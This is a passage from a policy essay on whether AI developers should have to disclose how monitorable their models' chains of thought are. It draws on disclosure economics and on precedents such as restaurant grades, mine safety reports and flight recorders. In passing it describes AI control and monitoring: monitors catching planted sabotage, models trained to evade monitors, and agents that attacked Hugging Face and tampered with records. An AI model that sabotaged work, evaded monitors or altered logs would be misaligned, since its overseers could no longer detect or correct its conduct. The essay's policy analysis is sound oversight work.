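*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*

If publishing costs 0.1, the lowest-scoring 20% of developers stay silent, and customers pay 0.1 for any of their models. A developer with a score of 0.15 stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 0.05. If the cost reaches 0.5, no developer publishes.

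Developers as a whole would be better off if none of them could publish their scores. Disclosure moves money from developers with low scores to those with high scores but leaves the average price at 0.5. The 80% who disclose pay 0.1 each to do so, an average of 0.08 across all developers. A mandate would make the other 20% pay too, raising the average to 0.1. In return, customers could tell a model that scores 0.02 from one that scores 0.18. That isn't worth much if the score only affects prices, but it could be worth a lot if the least readable models cause most of the harm.

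Running a monitorability test should cost a developer little compared with training a model. Disclosing the results could cost it more because of what rivals would learn. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the value of a firm's future cash flows. According to Smith, firms' willingness to disclose depends heavily on whether one firm's good news is also good news for its competitors.

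Suppose Larch has built an excellent monitor that Alder can't copy. Larch has good reason to publish the results, because doing so would attract customers and might discourage Alder from competing for the most cautious ones. Now suppose Larch has found a way to add a loop that saves a fifth of its training budget without making the model harder to read. Larch would probably keep this quiet, because Alder could add the same loop and save money too.

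Customers therefore can't infer much when Larch keeps its architecture secret, since it would hide a good design as well as a bad one. They have more reason to be suspicious if it withholds a test score, because the score alone gives rivals much less to copy.

### Developers that might not know

Ronald Dye (1985) and later Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) dropped a different assumption, that customers know the firm has the information. Suppose publishing is free again and a developer has a score with probability *p*. If a developer publishes nothing, customers can't tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

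The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no score, and their models average 0.5. Another share, *pT*, have scores below the cutoff, and their models average *T*/2. The average for all silent developers is

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pT*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so this average must equal *T*. Multiplying out gives

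*pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*T* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*))/*p*

If half of developers have a score, the cutoff below which they can keep quiet is about 0.41. If 90% have one, the cutoff falls to about 0.24, so roughly the worst-scoring quarter of those developers can still keep quiet.

Substituting this cutoff into the expression for the silent group gives a total silent share of √(1 − *p*), so a few developers without a score can allow many others to hide a bad one. If 10% of developers have no score, about 32% say nothing, and two-thirds of those are hiding a bad result. If only 1% have no score, 10% say nothing, and nine out of ten of those are hiding a bad result.

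Developers can be unaware of things about their own models. OpenAI, for example, accidentally graded chains of thought during training. A small developer could plausibly say that it had never tried to measure monitorability. That would be harder to claim for a large developer that uses CoT monitors on its own agents, but even a large developer might not have run the more demanding tests, such as training a model to evade the monitor.

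Smith notes that the same model also applies to a firm that has the information but can't credibly convey it. This may be the more serious problem here, because there is no agreed way to measure monitorability. Grossman restricts his result to facts that a third party can check, such as the weight of a diamond. He excludes a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, because "best" isn't specific enough to verify. A developer's claim that its models are highly monitorable is also too vague to verify.

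Disclosing a number only helps if people agree on the test. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute got very different figures when they measured how well Astra controls its chain of thought. If Larch's monitor catches 60 of 100 planted acts of sabotage and Alder's catches 80 of a different 100, a customer can't tell whether Alder's model is easier to monitor or the sabotage in its test was easier to spot.

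Developers can also choose which results to publish. Milgrom considers a buyer who can only take in a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. This inference works only if the buyer knows how many facts the salesman started with. Suppose Larch runs nine tests whose scores are pure chance, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best score will average 0.9, and a customer who thinks Larch ran only one test will be badly misled. Milgrom acknowledges that the full-disclosure result assumes buyers can detect when a seller is holding something back.

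### Customers who trust silence

Even with a perfect test, unraveling needs customers who are suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The other, the receiver, then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess, whatever the number. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

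In the experiment, senders instead revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the withheld numbers. When asked, senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. So senders seem to have understood the game and withheld bad numbers because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

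Suppose senders hide only 1s and 2s, and hide them equally often. The right guess after silence is then 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent.

The effect is easy to add to the market for AI models. Let a share *n* of customers assume that a silent developer is average and expect a score of 0.5, while the others correctly expect *T*/2. If the price is the average of what customers expect, the cutoff satisfies

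*T* = *n*/2 + (1 − *n*)*T*/2, which gives *T* = *n*/(1 + *n*)

If a quarter of customers are this trusting, the lowest 20% of developers stay silent, the same share as with a disclosure cost of 0.1. If all customers are this trusting, every developer below 0.5 stays silent.

Companies that buy AI agents may be warier than people in an experiment, and some employ specialists to assess suppliers. But Jin and colleagues found that participants were not skeptical enough "in the absence of repeated feedback", and buyers get little feedback about monitorability, because a company whose monitor missed an act of sabotage may never find out.

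### Harm that customers don't bear

Some of the benefits of monitoring go to people who never bought the model, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This alone doesn't stop unraveling, because if customers care even slightly about monitorability and disclosure is free, every developer still gains a little by publishing. But when the gain is that small, even a small disclosure cost could outweigh it.

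Suppose customers value monitorability at only a share *s* of what it is worth to everyone. A developer at the cutoff then gets *sT* − *c* by publishing and *sT*/2 by staying silent, so

*T* = 2*c*/*s*

How much a given cost reduces disclosure in a market depends on how much of the benefit customers capture. With a cost of 0.1 and customers who capture the full benefit, the cutoff is 0.2, as before. If customers capture only a quarter of the benefit, the cutoff rises to 0.8 and four in five developers don't disclose. If customers capture a fifth or less, no developer discloses.

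Grossman also considers warranties as a partial substitute for disclosure. A buyer may be unable to verify how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily verify that it broke down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers will suspect a manufacturer that offers less than full cover, which pushes it to offer full cover. Larch could similarly promise to compensate customers if its agent deletes their files, without explaining how readable the model is.

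But warranties suit AI agents less well than cars. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas an agent's failures also depend on what customers ask it to do and what they give it access to. Larch might refuse to offer a full warranty because it fears careless customers, even if its model is very good. A warranty to customers also doesn't compensate strangers whose systems the agent attacks.

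### Whether developers would run the tests

The discussion so far leaves out that developers choose whether to obtain a score. A disclosure mandate can affect that choice, sometimes for the worse.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) analysed a seller that can test its product for free when buyers can't see whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers don't believe a seller that says it doesn't know its product's quality. Because testing is free, they assume the seller tested the product and hid a bad result. The seller therefore tests and publishes the result.

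If the law makes sellers disclose any test results they have, and sellers obey it, buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, and they treat its product as average. Suppose Larch doesn't yet know its score. It gets 0.5 for certain if it doesn't test, and if it does, it gets its score, which is also 0.5 on average. Larch therefore gains nothing on average from testing, and even a small cost or a dislike of risk will put it off. The rule could therefore discourage testing and reduce what the public knows, which it was meant to increase.

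Steven Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandates for sellers. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers may acquire too much information because they can publish good news and bury bad news. The earlier formulas give an idea of how strong this incentive is. Suppose half of all developers have tested, so the cutoff and the price of a silent developer's model are both about 0.41. If Larch tests, it has a 59% chance of a score above 0.41, which will average about 0.71, and otherwise it can stay silent and get 0.41. Its expected price is about 0.59, compared with 0.41 without a test. Larch would therefore pay up to 0.17 for a test that does nothing to improve its model. (The rounded figures suggest 0.18, but the exact gain is 0.17.)

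A disclosure duty removes this gain. Larch will still test if the result is useful, for example because it lets Larch fix a fault or lets customers choose a safer way to use the model. If customers pay for the whole benefit, Larch has the right incentive to test. Shavell therefore concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they know.

Customers don't pay for the whole benefit of monitorability. A test that leads Larch to repair its monitor may protect many outsiders, but Larch counts only what it and its customers gain. Testing that looks excessive in Shavell's model could therefore be useful, and a rule that requires developers to disclose only existing results might discourage it. The simplest solution is to require developers to run a specified test and publish the result. Redwood Research's proposal would do this for opaque serial depth, since companies would have to report the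 figure even if they hadn't planned to measure it.

A requirement to test also makes it harder for developers to claim ignorance. In Dye's model, the requirement raises *p* to 1 for every developer that complies, and the cutoff falls to zero. Developers would still need a reason to comply, so someone would have to check that they had run the test properly.

### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on voluntary disclosure. The index, now in its third edition, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports about their flagship models. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two members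 of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores, and these challenges raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. If unraveling worked well, most companies should have scored much closer to IBM.

The low average score is more informative than its fall since 2024, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators, left only nine unchanged, and made some of the others harder to satisfy. They also scored a different group of companies, several of which hadn't prepared reports. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

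Companies seem to choose what to disclose much as the senders in the experiment did. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a product, whereas reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Only three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Five described their architectures in detail, and six, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model.

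The index measures disclosure, not quality, so it can't show whether a silent company has something bad to hide. Some of the silence probably reflects the legal and competitive risks of disclosure. The researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may keep quiet about computing power because they compete on it. Developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

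IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but IBM may have had less to lose. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, and rivals at the frontier would probably learn little from it. Wan and colleagues think company priorities matter more, because practices vary enormously and the market doesn't seem to force companies either to disclose or to stay silent. One company that refused to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

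The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers guess that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one. Unraveling depends on that reward, because it starts when the best firm gains by standing out.

None of the 100 indicators measures monitorability. The closest one is whether users can see a model's intermediate tokens, which include its chain of thought. A developer could therefore improve its score by showing users this raw text, a step that Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend. Davies and Bearman's audit is narrower but more relevant. It also found incomplete disclosure, even among three developers that report on monitorability.

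Developers sometimes disclose bad news without being forced to, as OpenAI did when it reported Astra's lower monitorability. Smith observes that managers in other industries also do this more often than these disclosure models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Pachocki's reply to the press report about Astra's architecture looks more like unraveling, because it came after critics had assumed the worst. But it took a leak and a public row to get one figure for the depth of OpenAI's models, and outsiders could not check it.

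Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly focus on private disclosure, so customers may now see a smaller share of what developers disclose. A confidential report can help a regulator, but it can't make customers suspicious of a company that stays silent, because customers don't know what any company has reported.

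### What a mandate would repair

A disclosure mandate would help most with developers that stay silent about their results. If every developer had to run the same test and publish the result, one with a low score could no longer pass as average, whether its silence had worked because customers trusted it or because it might not have known its score. Developers also couldn't publish only the best of nine results. These gains depend on everyone using the same test.

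The mandate would force disclosure on developers that had stayed silent because disclosure would hurt them, including some that were protecting a valuable design rather than hiding a bad score. A legislature can limit the harm by making test scores public and sending architectural details only to a regulator or qualified evaluators. Customers don't need to know how Larch built its loop if they can trust the score, but someone has to see enough of the model to make the score trustworthy.

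A mandate also wouldn't make customers care about harm to strangers. Suppose Larch publishes its score of 60 and Alder publishes a score of 85, but Larch's model is cheaper. A customer who captures a quarter of the benefit of monitoring may reasonably choose Larch. Even with fully informed customers, Larch would still have too little reason to give up its loop or its wording penalty. The score would change what Larch builds only if it affected something besides sales, such as Larch's liability to outsiders, its insurance premiums, or a regulator's decision to allow the release.

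## What mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries

For decades, lawmakers have forced firms in other industries to publish unflattering facts about themselves. Economists have found fairly good evidence that these rules change how firms behave. There is less evidence that they reduce harm to people, and later scrutiny has weakened the most famous example.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest health inspection on a card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its numerical score. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers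 now saw the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspections with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

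Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Their scores still rose by 3.9%. Inspectors issued a card to every restaurant in these cities too, so the existence of an official grade may have mattered more than the duty to show it. Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may instead have started cleaning because they expected display to become compulsory soon. Still, the result suggests that a regulator could have some effect just by giving every AI model an official monitorability score in a standard format.

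Higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner, since inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could damage a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found that they fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates the paper identified.

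Ho and colleagues collected much more data and concluded that the finding was wrong. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years before grading began, and a single large egg ranch seems to have been the main cause. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, reported salmonella cases fell from 20.3 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 12.0 in 1998. In Los Angeles they fell less, from 20.0 to 16.1.

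There was also a statistical problem. The original study used other digestive disorders as a second comparison, because restaurant grades shouldn't affect ulcers. The effect of grading should then be

effect = (food-borne change in LA − food-borne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in LA − other digestive change elsewhere)

With the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere", and changes measured in logarithms, this gives

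(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

which is practically nothing. But the 2003 model didn't let food-borne illness and other disorders follow separate trends outside Los Angeles. On the same data, it replaces both outside trends with their average, −0.05, and gives

(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

or a fall of about a quarter. (The published estimates, from unrounded figures, are 0.02 and −0.28.) When Ho and colleagues used the whole of the rest of California for comparison, as the original study had, correcting the model shrank the effect but didn't remove it. It became statistically indistinguishable from zero once they also counted campylobacter, a very common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

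In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion but accept that the decline is insignificant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but it is hard to see why the rule would have helped Orange County more than Los Angeles itself, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of such spillovers. However, an earlier version of Ho and colleagues' paper notes that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, so the grades may have prevented some illness without anyone being able to tell.

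Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Customers therefore probably responded to the grades, but without the hospital data it is harder to rule out that inspectors became more lenient. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a later experiment in San Francisco that supports the conclusion that customers respond. Posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to earn a second one.

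### Labels on salad dressing

Restaurants had no standard way to disclose their hygiene before 1998, so the Los Angeles case is weak evidence about markets where firms can already disclose and some choose not to. American salad dressing was such a market until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required nutrition labels on most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change.

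Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't. Unraveling begins this way, with sellers of the best products disclosing first, but here it stopped partway. The unlabelled dressings still varied a great deal in fat content, and shoppers couldn't tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one. When the law required labels on all of them, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

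A label costs very little and any laboratory can check it, so conditions for voluntary disclosure were close to ideal. If disclosure was incomplete under those conditions, it will probably be much less complete for monitorability, which is harder to measure and can reveal more to rivals. Mathios' result is also the clearest evidence that a mandate can add something to a market where good firms already disclose.

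Fat, however, mostly harms the person who eats it. In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, an article drawn from a US Department of Agriculture report, Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff conclude that mandatory labels are usually better at informing buyers than at reducing harm to others. They add that a label may at first change what manufacturers produce more than what shoppers buy. A monitorability score has to address both problems, because customers know little about how readable a model is and some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

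### Disclosure to investors

Investors, like customers, can penalize a firm for a bad disclosure. The United States had required companies listed on its stock exchanges to publish regular financial reports since 1934. In 1964 Congress extended this duty to most larger companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of on an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the newly covered companies with listed ones that the law didn't affect.

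Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, shares in the most affected companies outperformed those of the listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%, after adjusting for the usual differences between firms. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. Investors evidently valued the requirement. Some of their gain may have come at the expense of company insiders, who could no longer exploit private information.

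Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, tested the result differently. Companies that moved from the over-the-counter market to the New York Stock Exchange before the law took on new disclosure duties, while those that moved afterwards generally had them already. If disclosure was worth as much as the earlier study implies, investors should have reacted more favourably to the earlier moves, but Battalio and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. The test is indirect, because companies choose when to move and a listing brings other benefits, but it makes the large gains less credible.

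Share prices also measure benefits to shareholders, while the main argument for a monitorability mandate concerns outsiders. Mining is a better comparison. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a separate notice after certain serious events, such as an inspector's order about an imminent danger.

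This rule is particularly useful to researchers because the safety records were already public elsewhere, and the rule put them where investors would see them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, and found that citations and injuries each fell by about 11% at the SEC-registered companies' mines relative to the others. Woody's commentary, *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives the sample as 151 registered mine owners and the fall in injuries as 13% in the draft it discusses.

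Investors seem to have reacted to the disclosures. According to an earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. The safety gains also came with lower labour productivity at the affected mines. This loss resembled the monitorability tax, and the owners accepted it under a rule that only required them to report.

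The fall in mining injuries is probably the most encouraging result for supporters of disclosure, because the investors who read the reports were not the people getting hurt. It also suggests that where developers publish a monitorability score matters. A score deep in a system card might have little effect until the developer has to repeat it in a document that its investors, lenders or insurers already read. Developers whose shares don't trade publicly would need a different document from the investor reports used in mining.

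### Disclosure to the neighbours

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas, and the salty wastewater that comes back up can reach rivers. Many US states responded by requiring operators to disclose information about their wells, including the chemicals used. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) studied whether the water got cleaner. It measured concentrations of salts typical of fracking, so the results didn't depend on what operators reported.

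Bonetti and colleagues found that the effect of fracking on surface water fell by 9% to 14% after the disclosure rules (another version of their paper gives 9% to 17%). They found no significant decline in fracking. Most of the improvement came from operators polluting less for a given amount of activity, and operators spilled wastewater less often.

Gas buyers can't tell which well their gas came from, so they are unlikely to have caused the change. Bonetti and colleagues attribute it to public pressure. The improvement was greatest where there were stronger local media, more civic activism and more protests. Disclosure gave journalists and activists information they could use, which suggests that the same rule would have done much less where nobody was already interested.

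Plenty of people take an interest in AI too, as the row over GPT-6 Astra showed, but OpenAI still released the model. A fracking company's neighbours know they are at risk, whereas Hugging Face had no particular reason to follow the monitorability of OpenAI's models until those models attacked it.

### Whether anyone needs to read it

The best-known critics of disclosure, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think results like these are exceptions. They argue that mandated disclosure has failed in one field after another. In a post about their book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The usual example is the long list of terms that people accept without reading.

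Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) argues that political pressures lead lawmakers to pass disclosure rules, that firms have little incentive to carry them out well, and that most people can't make good use of the information they receive. An ordinary customer of Larch would have the same trouble, because even a clear statement that a monitor catches 60 of 100 planted acts of sabotage is hard to interpret without knowing who planted them.

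The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as working, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge largely by whether a disclosure informs people and improves their decisions. *Disclosure*, a review of the psychological research by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), found that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a significant effect on the firms that provide it, "sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse". On this view, a mine can become safer even if almost nobody reads its owner's annual report, because a few investors do or because its managers dislike having to report its injuries.

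Disclosure can also change behavior for the worse. One mechanism in Loewenstein and colleagues' review is moral licensing, in which people who have admitted to something feel freer to do it. A doctor who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel less obliged to give neutral advice. Larch's managers could likewise feel that publishing a score of 60 had fulfilled their duty, and release a model they would otherwise have hesitated over. Nobody has tested this with AI developers.

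The critique therefore applies strongly to a rule that relies on ordinary customers to understand monitorability, but much less to one aimed at specialists. Davies and Bearman's indicators are aimed at specialists, since only experts could interpret most of them. Those experts would still need some way to impose consequences on developers for bad scores.

### Four conditions

Disclosure seems more likely to change a firm's behaviour when the measure is simple and comparable across firms, its readers can punish a bad result, the firm controls the cause of the result, and someone independent does the measuring. Not every case above met all four conditions, and monitorability reporting currently meets none of them fully.

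| Condition | Restaurants | Salad dressing | Mines | Fracking | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, comparable measure | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Reader able to punish | Diners | Shoppers | Investors | Residents and the press | Weak |
| Cause the firm controls | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Independent measurement | County inspectors | Any laboratory | Government inspectors, for citations | Water samples | Partly |

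These conditions are rough lessons from a handful of cases, and researchers may be more inclined to study mandates that seem to have worked. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee success. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards for nursing homes led patients to choose better-rated homes only to a minimal extent. Fracking disclosure shows that a simple measure isn't always necessary, at least when journalists and activists are willing to interpret a complicated one.

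Monitorability does worst on the first condition, because developers and outside testers don't all use the same tests. A mandate could fix this by naming one test, but the test would need regular updates as models improve, and changing the criteria can shift scores more than disclosure does. Los Angeles changed its restaurant scoring criteria in July 1997, before it introduced grade cards, and Jin and Leslie estimate that the new criteria raised scores by 8.1 points and the cards raised them by 4.4.

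If Larch's score went from 60 to 68 in a year when the regulator revised the test, nobody could tell whether its model had become easier to monitor. The regulator would have to run both the old and new tests on some of the same models, so a law should probably require developers to keep older models available for testing.

A single grade also works better when customers want the same thing, as almost every diner wants a clean kitchen. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that a report card for health insurers would work less well, since some customers want the cheapest care and others the best. Similarly, one of Larch's customers may fear sabotage by a coding agent, while another only wants to know why the model turned down a loan application. A few scores might serve them better than one, as long as there are not so many that nobody reads them.

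The second condition, that readers can punish a developer for a poor result, is also mostly unmet. At present, a low monitorability score has no automatic consequences for the developer. Its customers may care only a little about readability, for the reasons given in the previous section. Investors would care more if a low score predicted lawsuits or lost contracts, as an imminent danger order presumably does for a mine. Large customers, insurers and government buyers could put some pressure on developers, and they can afford to employ people who understand the tests.

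On the third condition, Larch controls its wording penalty and its loop, but not the effect of a better base model. Developers may also need more time than restaurants to improve their scores. A restaurant can start washing its utensils properly the next day, and Los Angeles let owners pay $161 for a new inspection once they had fixed their problems. Jin and Leslie found that the grades had their full effect on scores by the second quarter of 1998. A developer that gets a bad score for a finished model may not be able to do much until the next one. This is a reason to test models during development, as Redwood Research has proposed.

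The UK institute and METR have independently tested some models, but developers decide what access to give them. Official inspections can be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project reports research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego's restaurant inspections and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Firms can also improve a measured result by turning away difficult cases, as some hospitals seem to have done in response to report cards on heart surgery.

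A well-designed mandate could supply the common test and much of the independent measurement, but it could do less about the cause. It would also have to attach some consequence to the score, so that someone who reads it can penalize a developer for a poor result.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Mine owners and drillers report injuries and spills after they have happened. A restaurant grade can reveal a dirty kitchen before it makes anyone ill. Monitorability is one step further from the harm, more like how well an inspector can see into the kitchen than how clean it is.

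A model's monitorability score therefore doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. Publishing the score helps only if someone monitors the model and acts on what they find. Under most current proposals, however, Larch could earn a good score without running a monitor outside the tests. A law could address this by also requiring developers to report how much of their agents' work they monitor.

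Loss of monitorability can also hide its own consequences. Inspectors who visit a mine that has become more dangerous can still see the hazards and issue more citations, but a monitor may raise fewer alarms when a model becomes harder to read. This was the objection to Astra's good record in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. Mandatory incident disclosure, which works reasonably well for mines, would therefore be unsafe on its own for AI models. A low incident count would be much stronger evidence of safety if the model also had a high monitorability score.

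It would also be very hard to find out whether a monitorability law had prevented any harm. Ho and colleagues struggled to detect the effect of restaurant grades even though California had roughly a thousand hospital admissions for food-borne illness a year. If a law reduced serious AI incidents by 20%, and incidents occurred independently, a standard statistical test would need about 350 incidents before the law and 280 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If there were ten incidents a year before the law, that would take 35 years of data before it and another 35 after it.

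No legislature will wait that long, and if incidents were common enough to give a quick answer, responding to them would be more urgent than evaluating a disclosure rule. Regulators would have to judge the law by whether monitors caught more planted misbehaviour, and hope that real misbehaviour is similar.

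## Rules that make products inspectable by design

A monitorability rule might require Larch to rebuild its model, whereas Los Angeles graded restaurants without requiring any of them to rebuild their kitchens. The closest precedents are therefore laws that require firms to build something in so that other people can inspect their work. Cars, airliners and telephone networks are all subject to such laws, and American lenders must be able to explain why they refused a loan. Some of these laws have worked for decades at low cost. The one for telephone networks cost hundreds of millions of dollars and created a target that Chinese hackers later reached.

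### Diagnostics in cars

A car with a worn-out catalytic converter pollutes more but drives much as it did before, so its owner may never notice. California therefore required cars to check their own emission controls. According to the California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet*, the first version of the requirement applied from the 1988 model year and covered only some of the components. The second, OBD II, covers virtually every part that can affect emissions. Carmakers began phasing it in for the 1994 model year, and all new cars had to have it by the 1996 model year. The federal environmental regulator, EPA (1996), dates its national requirement to February 1993.

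For example, a car checks its catalytic converter with two oxygen sensors, one in front of the converter and one behind. The converter stores and releases oxygen as it cleans the exhaust, so when it is healthy, the front reading swings up and down while the rear reading stays fairly steady. If the rear reading starts to swing like the front one, the converter has stopped working properly. The car's computer then stores a code, P0420, and turns on the "check engine" light.

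The code means the same thing on a Ford as on a Toyota, and any standard scanner can read it. This made inspection much easier. States that test cars for pollution can plug a scanner into a 1996 or newer model instead of measuring its exhaust. The EPA notes that the Clean Air Act directs it to make such checks part of state inspection programmes. Inspectors also check whether the car has recently completed its self-tests, because otherwise a driver could erase the codes just before the inspection and pass.

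A fault code is of little use to a mechanic who can't find out how to fix the fault, so EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1995) required carmakers to share the necessary repair information. Jalopnik's *How OBD-II Changed Car Repair For Better Or Worse* traces today's "right to repair" disputes, about who controls a car's data, to OBD-II.

Carmakers paid for the sensors and software and presumably passed much of the cost on to buyers. The California Air Resources Board argues that the system also encourages carmakers to build more durable emission controls. This is plausible, because a warning light during the warranty period can mean a repair at the carmaker's expense.

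But the codes only cover faults that engineers anticipated, and a part can deteriorate somewhat without crossing the threshold for a warning. The readings also come from the carmaker's own software, so they offer little protection against a carmaker that cheats, as Volkswagen did on emissions. And because the system was designed around exhaust, it is of little use for electric cars, so California had to write a new diagnostic standard covering their battery packs, power electronics and charging systems. According to InsideEVs, the standard applies to 40% of each carmaker's electric and plug-in hybrid models for 2026 and to all of them from 2027, about 30 years after OBD II.

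An activation probe also has the first of these limits, and it is harder to standardise than a trouble code. Every petrol car has a catalytic converter that does roughly the same job, but activations that indicate deception in Larch's model may not indicate it in Alder's.

### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. Airlines pay for both, and crash investigators use them. The first American requirements, in the late 1950s, covered a few measurements, such as altitude and airspeed, while newer airliners must record at least 88.

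American law restricts the use of cockpit recordings because pilots would have good reason to speak less freely if their employers and the press could listen. Investigators may publish the relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, and the aviation regulator does not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. A court can still order disclosure to the parties in a lawsuit if they need it for a fair trial, usually on condition that they keep it confidential.

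Similar limits could work for raw CoTs. If every troubling sentence could lead to a fine, Larch might train its model's CoTs to look safe, but barring CoTs from court altogether would make it harder to hold developers accountable. The compromise for cockpit recordings could avoid both problems by letting investigators read CoTs freely and giving courts access only when necessary.

A recording also has to survive until someone needs it. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the blowout. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. AI agents may also tamper with the record, as some did in the attack on Hugging Face, so a law on CoT records should require developers to keep a copy that their agents can't edit.

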